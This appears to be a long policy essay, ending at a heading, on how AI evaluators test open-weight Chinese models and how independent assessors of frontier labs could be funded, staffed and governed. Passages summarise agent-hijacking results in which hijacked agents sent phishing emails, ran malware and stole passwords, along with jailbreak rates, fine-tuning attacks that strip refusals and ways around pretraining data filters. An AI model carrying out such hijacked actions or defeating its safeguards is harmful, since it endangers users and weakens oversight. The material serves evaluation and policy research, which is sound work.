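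Contamination isn't the only possible explanation, because the two tests involve different work and the best models may be approaching the maximum score on the public one. Readers also have little information for judging whether PortBench is a good test. In May CAISI promised to publish a detailed description, but its July report gave only a brief one.

The finding that V4 Pro was behind doesn't depend entirely on secret questions. On a public hacking benchmark, V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. However, CAISI built that benchmark too, and it estimated V4 Pro's score from only some of the tasks. The abstract puzzles came from an outside body, the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI says it chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing any results. That would rule out the worst kind of cherry-picking, but readers have to take CAISI's word for it.

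People outside government also run private tests, and their results don't always agree with the official view. In April the White House claimed that models distilled from American ones perform comparably only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM 5.1's hacking ability. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. CAISI's July tests mostly covered different skills, exploiting flaws and solving hacking puzzles, so both results could be right.

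**Choice of comparison models.** One of the four American models CAISI compared with DeepSeek was gpt-oss, an open model, so Hartford is wrong to write that CAISI made no comparison with other open models. But the headline findings mostly used closed models. CAISI's table for Kimi K2 Thinking includes both gpt-oss and DeepSeek V3.1, which look fairly evenly matched. DeepSeek scored higher in software engineering, 54.8% to 42.6%, while gpt-oss scored higher on both hacking tests.

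The complaint applies better to safeguards. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's resistance to misuse, it compared the model with closed American models and open Chinese ones, but no open American ones. A reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models being Chinese and how much from their being open. The American models also had their developers' filters switched on, while the Chinese models ran without any. Someone who downloads the weights would get the model without filters, but a company that hosts an open model can add its own.

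CAISI claimed that DeepSeek cost more to reach a similar level of performance. Hartford describes this as a claim about cost per token and complains that CAISI gave no method. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* indicates that the full report explained how CAISI paired the models.

The choice of model for the comparison still matters a great deal. In May 2026 CAISI excluded American models that were much weaker or much more expensive per token than V4 Pro, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both models solved reliably. V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Both comparisons can be accurate, but a buyer who saw only the first would get a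 very different impression of DeepSeek's prices from one who saw only the second.

Prices also affect how much hacking an attacker can afford. UK AISI gave every model the same limit of 100 million tokens on the simulated network. A full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so $85 would buy about 70 runs with V4 Pro. An equal token limit is a reasonable way to compare skill, but it may understate what an attacker with a fixed budget could do with a cheap open model. It may also hold back models that need many tokens. Simon Willison quotes figures showing that GLM-5.2 uses more tokens per task than other leading open models.

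Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first report as a contest between "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford calls this industrial policy, which fairly describes Lutnick's statement. CAISI was more careful, and MeriTalk quotes its warnings that the measurements had known limitations and that including a model did not imply it was better than any other.

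Later reports include findings that a propagandist would probably have left out, such as V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. This is decent evidence that CAISI wasn't simply writing what Lutnick wanted to hear. It doesn't address the complaint that CAISI publishes full reports on Chinese models and uses American ones only for comparison. The pause in its publications may have made that imbalance worse.

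Hartford's best point is that DeepSeek's app differs from its weights, a distinction Hartford accuses NIST of deliberately blurring. Anything typed into the app goes to servers in China, but someone who runs the weights locally need not send DeepSeek anything. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI tested downloaded weights, so its results don't show what DeepSeek does with its users' data. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) agrees that running a model locally greatly reduces the risk to data, and notes that nobody had verified a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system.

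But Hartford goes too far in suggesting that a local model is safe because it sends no data anywhere. A hijacked agent running on its owner's computer can still do damage if it has access to email or the internet. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. That is a flaw in the model, and it matters just as much wherever the developer is based. Censorship, by contrast, is closely tied to the developer's country. It matters to a school or newspaper choosing a model, but it has almost no effect on whether somebody could use the weights to make a weapon.

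Even careful readers confuse hijacking results with jailbreaking results. Meinhardt and colleagues write that CAISI found DeepSeek's models 12 times more susceptible to jailbreaking, but CAISI gave that figure for hijacking. The error does little harm here because the jailbreaking rates, 94% and 8%, also differ by a factor of about 12. It could have mattered with GLM-5.2, which resisted every public hijacking attack but answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

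### Less capable, easier to misuse, too dangerous to release

People cite official evaluations as evidence that an open model is less capable than its rivals, easier to misuse, or too dangerous to release. Evidence for one of these claims can be useless for another, or even count against it.

All five reports address capability, and they provide good evidence that Chinese open models were behind the leading American models when CAISI tested them, though the size of the gap is less certain.

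The reports on DeepSeek's 2025 models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also cover misuse, and show that the models helped with at least some harmful tasks that safeguards should have stopped. But CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, so its safeguard results show only the minimum help an attacker could get. A high refusal rate would be reassuring about careless users, but not about a determined attacker.

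None of the reports shows that a model is too dangerous to release. CAISI and UK AISI set no release threshold and did not estimate how many more attacks a release would cause. The Kimi K3 report comes closest to measuring marginal risk because it compares the model with GLM-5.2, which attackers could already download. Kimi K3 was clearly better at hacking, but someone would still have to estimate how much harm the extra ability would do.

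Lutnick treated DeepSeek's poor performance as a reason to consider it dangerous. That may make sense for a company choosing reliable software, but poor hacking performance is reassuring when the decision is whether to release a model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* uses the Kimi K3 results this way to suggest that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. Conversely, an advocate who shows that official tests underrate open models also shows that those models are more dangerous than the tests suggest. For example, Dual Use's *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* describes a private hacking test in which V4 Pro added little on its own but a good deal in combination with GLM 5.1. Official tests that run one model at a time would miss that improvement.

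The same lag can also sound comforting or alarming. Lutnick saw American dominance in the 2025 results. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic's Jack Clark (2026) highlighted UK AISI's warning that defenders have only a short time to prepare.

Developers have made the release decisions. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software vulnerabilities, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, and then decided for itself when to publish the weights. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the model. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

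Moonshot's rule is closer to a release threshold than anything in the official reports, but it isn't strict. If the frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could publish a very dangerous model as long as a closed one was slightly better. Open developers also rely on private evidence. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures at launch, because the weights weren't yet public.

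### A checklist for the next report

1. Decide which claim the result supports: lower ability, easier misuse or a release that is too dangerous.
2. Find out what the assessor tested. It could be the downloaded weights, the developer's own service or a version with the refusals removed.
3. Check whether each model had its filters on or off.
4. Look for the names and release dates of the comparison models. For a release decision, the best open model already available matters more than the best closed one.
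5. See whether the model does much worse on private tests than on public ones, and whether the private tests measure the same skill.
6. Count the tasks and attempts. Be wary of any percentage based on ten attempts.
7. Check the limits on tokens and money, and whether the assessor tried hard to get the best out of the model.
8. List the ways in which a simulated target was easier than a real one.
9. Read the tables before the press release.

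## Checking who controls access and publication

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. The developer also decides how long that access lasts, which employees METR may question and what confidential information it may publish. An evaluator that wants access again has a reason to be tactful, even if a harsh report wouldn't reduce its income.

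Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish the authority to design a test from control over the computers, data and models it needs. In twelve African evaluation projects and in joint tests by government institutes, they found that evaluators who had only the authority to design tests were at most partly independent. In one 2025 exercise, Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models.

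Adan and colleagues would judge an evaluator's independence by whether it can choose its targets without approval, publish without restriction, continue its work from one model to the next, and run hostile tests without risking its access. By that standard, no evaluator of unreleased closed models is fully independent.

A developer can refuse to submit a model for assessment. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British safety institute, evidently UK AISI. The refusal does not seem to have ended their relationship. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer by a Foreign Office minister on 3 December, states that the institute has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and still tests the most capable models before deployment.

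A developer can also give assessors too little time to test a model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* describes METR's complaint about the time it had to evaluate OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025. METR thought that more effort would have drawn better performance out of the models, so the short testing period probably made them look less capable, and therefore safer, than they were. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety.

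### The terms announced in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. Such evaluators are called embedded assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) compares them to the inspectors whom banks and nuclear plants already admit.

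Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release, but a model can do damage inside the company long before that. The risk also depends heavily on the company's own controls, which nobody can test by sending the model questions.

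Anthropic and OpenAI have offered rather different terms.

| Assessor and host | Size or length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Employee-like | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and records, approved staff | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what staff say |
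| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Models and records from one large training run | Redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | Models' internal workings | Will publish, but mainly advises OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's new terms give METR much more freedom than it had before. Under the earlier terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, though it did neither.

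Anthropic announced the change on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto what the six METR staff publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

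A report three weeks later showed how much a developer can remove even without a veto over publication. In August, before the announcement, METR had begun studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on site, held about fifteen interviews and received no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

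METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI but was very unsure.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by acknowledging that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

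Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy might justify keeping the material from the public, but not from a committee that would hold it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

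Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival could learn a lot from details of its training. But the same reason would justify withholding almost anything useful, and those rivals include every open developer. Byrne's proposal is a sensible way to test it. If Anthropic trusts six METR employees with the evidence, it is hard to see why a small group of outsiders bound to secrecy could not check METR's interpretation.

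OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access.

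Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce can tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI pays for the computing.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's similar right to explain the limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another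 way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

That last rule could matter a lot, because employees often know about problems that nobody has written down. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

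*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is normal for software flaws, since early publication would help attackers. A finding about the company's conduct involves no flaw to patch, so delaying it mostly protects the company's reputation.

Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an independent assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly rejected the idea.

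Anthropic's terms look better on paper, mainly because METR gets wider access. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. The same is true of OpenAI and its assessors. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its government examiner after a bad report, an AI developer can let its agreement with an assessor lapse.

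Charnock and colleagues propose a fixed schedule of reports, at least quarterly, and a right to redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. A schedule would help, because outsiders would notice if the reports stopped.

### Who can repeat the test

Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and run a public hacking benchmark on it. If CAISI got a score wrong, a student or an engineer at a rival company could find the mistake without permission from CAISI or Z.ai. An advocate who distrusts CAISI can therefore still use its results once a few outsiders have reproduced them.

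Most claims about closed models don't get this kind of check. Outsiders can test a released model through its paid service, but the developer may change its filters between tests or ban the tester's account. Outsiders can't test models that stay inside the company at all, so readers have to take the assessor's word. METR's estimate of 1.9 is probably honest and careful, but nobody outside can repeat the interviews or see the redacted data.

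Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so talk of auditors "verifying" a company's claims is premature. If Cotra is right, publishing the evidence matters more than choosing honest assessors, because honest people can misread evidence when the science is this new.

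This secrecy affects open models too, because the marginal risk of an open release depends partly on how well closed models' safeguards work. Outsiders can try to break those safeguards, but only the closed model's developer knows how many misusers it catches. So an open developer may face limits based partly on a rival's figures that outsiders can't verify.

Open weights don't let outsiders check everything. An assessor can still keep its benchmark private, and people who download GLM-5.3 can't see what Z.ai trained it on or how it behaved inside the company. They can test what the model does now, which is most of what matters for misuse, but they can't check whether Z.ai was careful.

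The more serious limit is that the decision to withhold a model has to be made before release, when outsiders have no more access to an open model than to a closed one. They can check a finding that the model is safe only after its weights are released and can no longer be withheld. They may never be able to check a finding that it is dangerous, because the model may then not be released.

A public preview would help somewhat. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service before publishing the weights, so outsiders could test it while the company could still withhold them. Testers normally can't use such a service to retrain the model to remove its refusals, as an attacker would. A developer could host altered copies for testers on its own machines, but this would take time and somebody would have to choose the testers.

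Later checks can still show how accurate the assessor is. Suppose it measures ten models before release and publishes its test code and records on the day the weights come out. Outside researchers can then repeat the measurements. If the results hold up for all ten models, there is good reason to believe the assessor's measurements of the eleventh. An assessor could build this record in a year or two, but it can't build a similar one for its estimates of catastrophic risk, because catastrophes are too rare. An assessor of closed models can't earn trust this way unless the developers open their records.

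### Testing by many independent groups

Many open-source advocates would rather have a large number of groups test models than trust one official assessor. They prefer this mainly because different people look for different things, and no single employer or donor can influence them all.

A little arithmetic shows how much this could help. Suppose an official result contains a mistake and that each outside group repeating the work has a 20% chance of noticing it. If ten groups work independently, the chance that at least one notices is

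1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

But more testers also produce more false alarms. Suppose 20 groups test a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a dangerous ability. The chance of at least one false report is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

People who want the model withheld will cite the one alarming report, while people who want it released will cite the other 19. If the model were dangerous, that report might come from the only group skilled enough to draw out its abilities, and siding with the majority would give the wrong answer. Distributed testing therefore still needs a competent judge to weigh the results, but it makes the judge easier to trust because everyone can see the same evidence.

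The arithmetic also depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. Ten groups that run the same benchmark with the same software may all miss the same error. Having many participants does not guarantee independence, as Kenya's part in the joint exercise shows. A network of small groups that all rely on one developer's free credits would share a weakness.

**Legal protection.** Testing a closed model's safeguards usually means trying to break them, which the developer's terms of service may forbid. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who do this risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find.

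The idea has support from people close to government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbors for third-party evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. Governor Newsom commissioned the report in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047.

Researchers who work with downloaded weights need a safe harbor less because they have no account to lose. They could still break the law by attacking other people's computers. No safe harbor should cover that, or stripping a dangerous model's safeguards and uploading the result publicly. A fair rule would protect people who test on their own machines and report what they find, whether the model is open or closed.

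A researcher who finds a serious flaw in an AI model needs somewhere to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recommends a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a coordination centre to pass reports on to every company affected. The centre is especially useful for open models, because a flaw also exists in every copy and adaptation, and the original developer may not know who runs them.

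Publishing the details of a flaw could help attackers for as long as old copies stay in use, but keeping them secret leaves the people who run those copies without a warning. Software security researchers face the same problem, and usually tell those who can fix the flaw first and everyone else later. This works less well when some of the people who have the weights are attackers.

Almost anyone with the test files can afford to run some tests, such as the one that puts GLM-5.2 on a simulated corporate network. Others, such as the laboratory trial of novices or OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, cost far more. Volunteers can't do such work in their spare time, and no single company gains much by paying for public results.

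Hazardous tests are a harder problem, because more testers can mean more danger. Few people should have access to a model trained to be as good as possible at biological weapons, and dozens of groups shouldn't each make their own to check one another's work. Two or three secure teams with different funders would be better, with a sceptic of the official view on at least one of them. Governments are the natural funders of these tests, since they already run secure laboratories and don't sell models. They could also pay independent groups to repeat the cheaper tests, which tends not to get done because it brings little recognition.

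### Tools and research that both sides share

Official assessors and open-source researchers already work together. In May 2024, UK AISI published its evaluation software, Inspect, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. A tester specifies the tasks, the tools a model may use and the scoring method, and Inspect runs the test and records what the model did. Anyone with the same files can repeat the evaluation on another model or check the scoring for errors. Assessors can still use Inspect to run bad tests or secret questions, but it removes one common excuse for results that nobody can reproduce.

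Anthropic says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face about having the company evaluate Anthropic's models. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face gains when people use open models, so it would have a motive to be hard on Anthropic. That motive could make it useful as one assessor among several.

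The most substantial joint project studied safeguards that still work after a developer publishes a model's weights. EleutherAI is a nonprofit that grew out of a volunteer group that built and released open language models. In 2025 its researchers worked with UK AISI on *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, with the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, as a co-author. The researchers asked whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never been trained on text about dangerous biology.

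Training a model to refuse requests leaves the knowledge in its weights, so O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the text before training. They used a list of suspicious terms to find documents that might be about biological threats, then used a small language model to select which of those to remove. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They used filtered text for some and the full set for others to see what the filtering did. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

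O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on texts about biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the existing safeguards the team tested. The team released the models openly, so anyone can repeat the attack or try a stronger one.

This improves on trained refusals, but a determined attacker might still defeat it. The hostile training used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training, and a richer attacker could use more. The models were small, and a larger one might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

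The researchers themselves found another weakness in filtering. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents, or a search tool that finds them, could get around much of the protection. Filtering would also be harder to apply to hacking, because a model that writes good software has to learn many of the same things as one that breaks into it. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro is a larger trial of the idea. Since the weights are public, outsiders can measure how much hacking ability the filtering removed and how easily an attacker can restore it.

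## Rules that could make an assessor acceptable

No existing assessor would satisfy every advocate, but the founders of a new one could settle the difficult questions before any particular model or company is at stake. They could draw on decades of experience with outside checks in financial auditing, credit rating and aircraft certification, including some major failures.

### How older systems failed

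Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid $27 million for the consulting and $25 million for the audit, so a harsh audit could have cost Andersen more than the audit fee. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Companies still hire their own auditors, and the board's inspectors have repeatedly complained of box-ticking.

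The credit-rating agencies that gave top ratings to risky mortgage debt before 2008 also depended on the companies they judged. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 put the agencies under closer supervision, with yearly inspections. It also required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which an independent body would assign agencies to securities. The commission never adopted such a system, so most issuers still choose and pay their agency.

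The aviation regulator let Boeing's employees carry out many of its official checks. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing was certifying 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself, and that 39% of employees in internal surveys perceived undue pressure from management. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A 2020 law limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protections for whistleblowers.

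The aviation case is the closest to AI, because AI developers still run most of the tests on their own models. The credit-rating case is the most discouraging, because the government let companies keep choosing their assessors even after a financial crisis.

### Who appoints the assessor

A founder can borrow from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. METR, Transluce, SecureBio, RAND and four other organisations founded the forum in December 2025. Adan and colleagues summarise the standard as requiring, at a minimum, that evaluators have open-ended access to query the model, enough time and computing power to explore, and the freedom to choose their methods and present their own results. Beth Barnes of METR helped write AEF-1, but so did Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who led the 2024 paper on marginal risk, so an advocate can't dismiss it as the work of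 people who all fear open models.

AEF-1 covers the conditions of a single evaluation, but at present the developer usually picks the evaluator first. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments as something for its member companies to use "where appropriate". Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires the largest developers to have an annual audit from 2028. The auditor must be financially independent, but the developer still hires it.

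Kalkar and colleagues propose having one body license assessors and a separately governed administrator assign them to developers. A developer could object to an assignment by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but couldn't choose the replacement.

The licensing body would need protection from politicians as well as companies, given what happened at CAISI in 2026. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove its board members, many of them from outside the AI and auditing industries. This would make it harder for one president to dismiss the leadership, but the board might take months to reach a decision.

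The supply of assessors is a more immediate difficulty. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on assessing frontier AI for specialised nonprofits and government institutes. If the administrator excludes teams with conflicts of interest and teams with no knowledge of biology, there might be two left. So far, no American state has created such a system. California passed a law in September under which a state agency will recognise qualified verification organisations, but no developer has to use one. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five verification organisations.

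### Who may work there

AEF-1 bars people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would ban such shares only for the lead auditor and let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them, because so many experts own shares. Former staff of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares quickly.

For open models, both rules have the same gap as Apollo Research's, because they ignore shares in the tested model's competitors. A better rule would bar the lead assessor from directly owning shares in any developer whose models compete with the one being tested, or in a company such as Nvidia that profits from open release. It would need an exception for ordinary index funds, which hold many of these companies. Even so, it would disqualify some of the best people, and others would want higher pay to give up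 their shares.

The assessor should also impose cooling-off periods on people who move between it and the companies it assesses, in either direction. None of the proposals settles how long these should last. Sarbanes–Oxley generally makes members of an audit team wait a year before they can take a client's top finance jobs, which seems a reasonable starting point. Several generations of AI models can come out in a year, so a recruit from OpenAI would no longer be judging former colleagues' latest work, but the recruit's knowledge could also be out of date by then.

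Brundage and colleagues offer a compromise in which recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead who has no such ties. They admit the lead could be a front for the person doing the real work, so they suggest requiring the lead to sign the findings, a rule that has improved results in financial auditing.

None of this would correct a shared belief that open models are dangerous. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for identifying ideological conflicts, and cite a warning that evaluators and laboratory staff may form a "monoculture". But they recommend borrowing a practice from forensic science, in which examiners sometimes receive simulated cases without knowing it. An AI assessor could use such cases to check whether its staff judge a model's abilities differently when told that it is open, though preparing convincing records would take work.

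### Who pays

A legally required levy would be a safer way to fund assessors than fees or donations. The levy's administrator would pay assessors from a common pool when they completed agreed stages of the work. Under Kalkar and colleagues' version, an assessor would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Open developers have reason to care about the rule on failures, because without it an assessor might have a financial reason to find danger.

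If 40 assessments a year cost $500,000 each and the developers covered by the law have a combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.02% of revenue would cover the $20 million total. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would pay $1,000 instead of $500,000 for its own assessment. Large companies, which mostly sell closed models, would pay nearly all the cost of testing open ones and would probably complain.

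Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a quicker, voluntary pool that the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Like the forum's existing safety fund, the pool would depend on closed developers. Kalkar and colleagues would keep companies out of a fund's management. They cite Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, as a warning about voluntary funding. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, but the board still depends on Meta for more money.

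Until a levy exists, an assessor that charges its clients should limit its dependence on any one of them. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Even a 15% limit would require at least seven clients, and a firm that assessed only the most advanced developers might not find that many. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI assessors may need a higher limit.

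The founder should also forbid the assessor from selling advice, repairs or software to the companies it assesses. Apollo Research, for example, would have to choose between evaluating a company and selling it monitoring tools. Anthropic's September 2026 partnership with Accenture to build an evaluation practice raises a similar concern, because a consulting firm could earn more from helping clients use Claude than from evaluating it. But the ban would reduce small evaluators' income and could exclude people who build monitoring tools, who are often good at finding the tools' weaknesses.

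### What the assessor publishes

The assessor should have the final say over its report, except for the narrow redactions Charnock and colleagues would allow. Some agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in autumn 2026 already come close to this.

Control over the text matters less if the developer withholds evidence. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in and couldn't query the model involved. Kalkar and colleagues would make "insufficient evidence" a formal result, so that a developer couldn't pass by withholding records. Brundage and colleagues would go further and let auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. That rule could be unfair to a small open developer that never kept the records, so the assessor should first establish that they exist.

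Government institutes broadly agree that evaluators should explain their methods, but haven't agreed on how much detail to give. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating which risk a test covers and what kind of user it represents. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute wants as much transparency as possible but would withhold hazardous data and details of successful jailbreaks. The UK institute also describes a discussion in which government institutes did not settle exactly what evaluators should share.

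A founder could require the assessor to publish its plan before testing, including the comparison models and what would count as a dangerous result. If a test question is too dangerous to publish, the assessor could file it with the appeal panel and publish its reason for withholding it. Favourable findings should also be public, so that smaller open developers can show them to customers.

### Who can repeat or contest a finding

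The assessor should keep records that would let another team repeat its work. Brundage and colleagues would let the developer correct factual errors in a draft and supply missing evidence. The record would include the developer's objections and the auditor's replies. If they still disagreed, the dispute would go to arbitration.

Kalkar and colleagues propose separate processes for disputes over access and disputes over results. An arbitrator would make binding decisions about what the developer must hand over. A second panel of assessors, who had no part in the original work, would review contested findings. A protected part of the common fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the first assessor could block. The panel's reviews would resemble the "skilled person" reviews that Britain's financial regulator can order, but nobody has set up such a panel for AI.

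If only developers can appeal, the appeals panel will correct false alarms much more often than false clearances. Suppose an assessor wrongly flags 10% of harmless models and wrongly clears 10% of dangerous ones, and the panel corrects four-fifths of the mistakes it sees. If every developer with a false alarm appeals, the rate of false alarms falls to 2%. The rate of false clearances stays at 10%, because no developer appeals a clearance. Correcting those as well would require giving a second assessor the right to challenge a clearance before the weights are public.

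Appeals also have to be fast, because a three-month appeal would about double the best open model's lag behind closed ones. Two weeks should usually be enough to repeat a disputed hacking test but not an eight-week laboratory trial, so in biology the panel would mostly have to re-examine the existing data. Developers would need to keep the weights private during the appeal, which is hard on those who turn out to be right.

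### Who makes the final decision

Kalkar and colleagues describe an assessor's findings as "evidence, not verdicts". Under their plan, lawmakers would decide which risks need assessment, and regulators or courts would decide what a finding means for a release. For open-weight models, a public body should announce the release threshold before testing starts. A named official could then compare the findings with that threshold and publish the reasons for blocking any release. A court could review the decision to block.

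This would give politicians a large role again, and they might use it as badly as they did when Fable went offline. But an official who must justify a decision against a published threshold has less room to favour a friend or settle a grudge. The threshold will need to be revised as models and defences change. Bommasani and colleagues recommend being able to replace the measure as well as adjust the number. A founder could add a rule that no revision applies to a model already under assessment.

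### Rules for the dispute over open models

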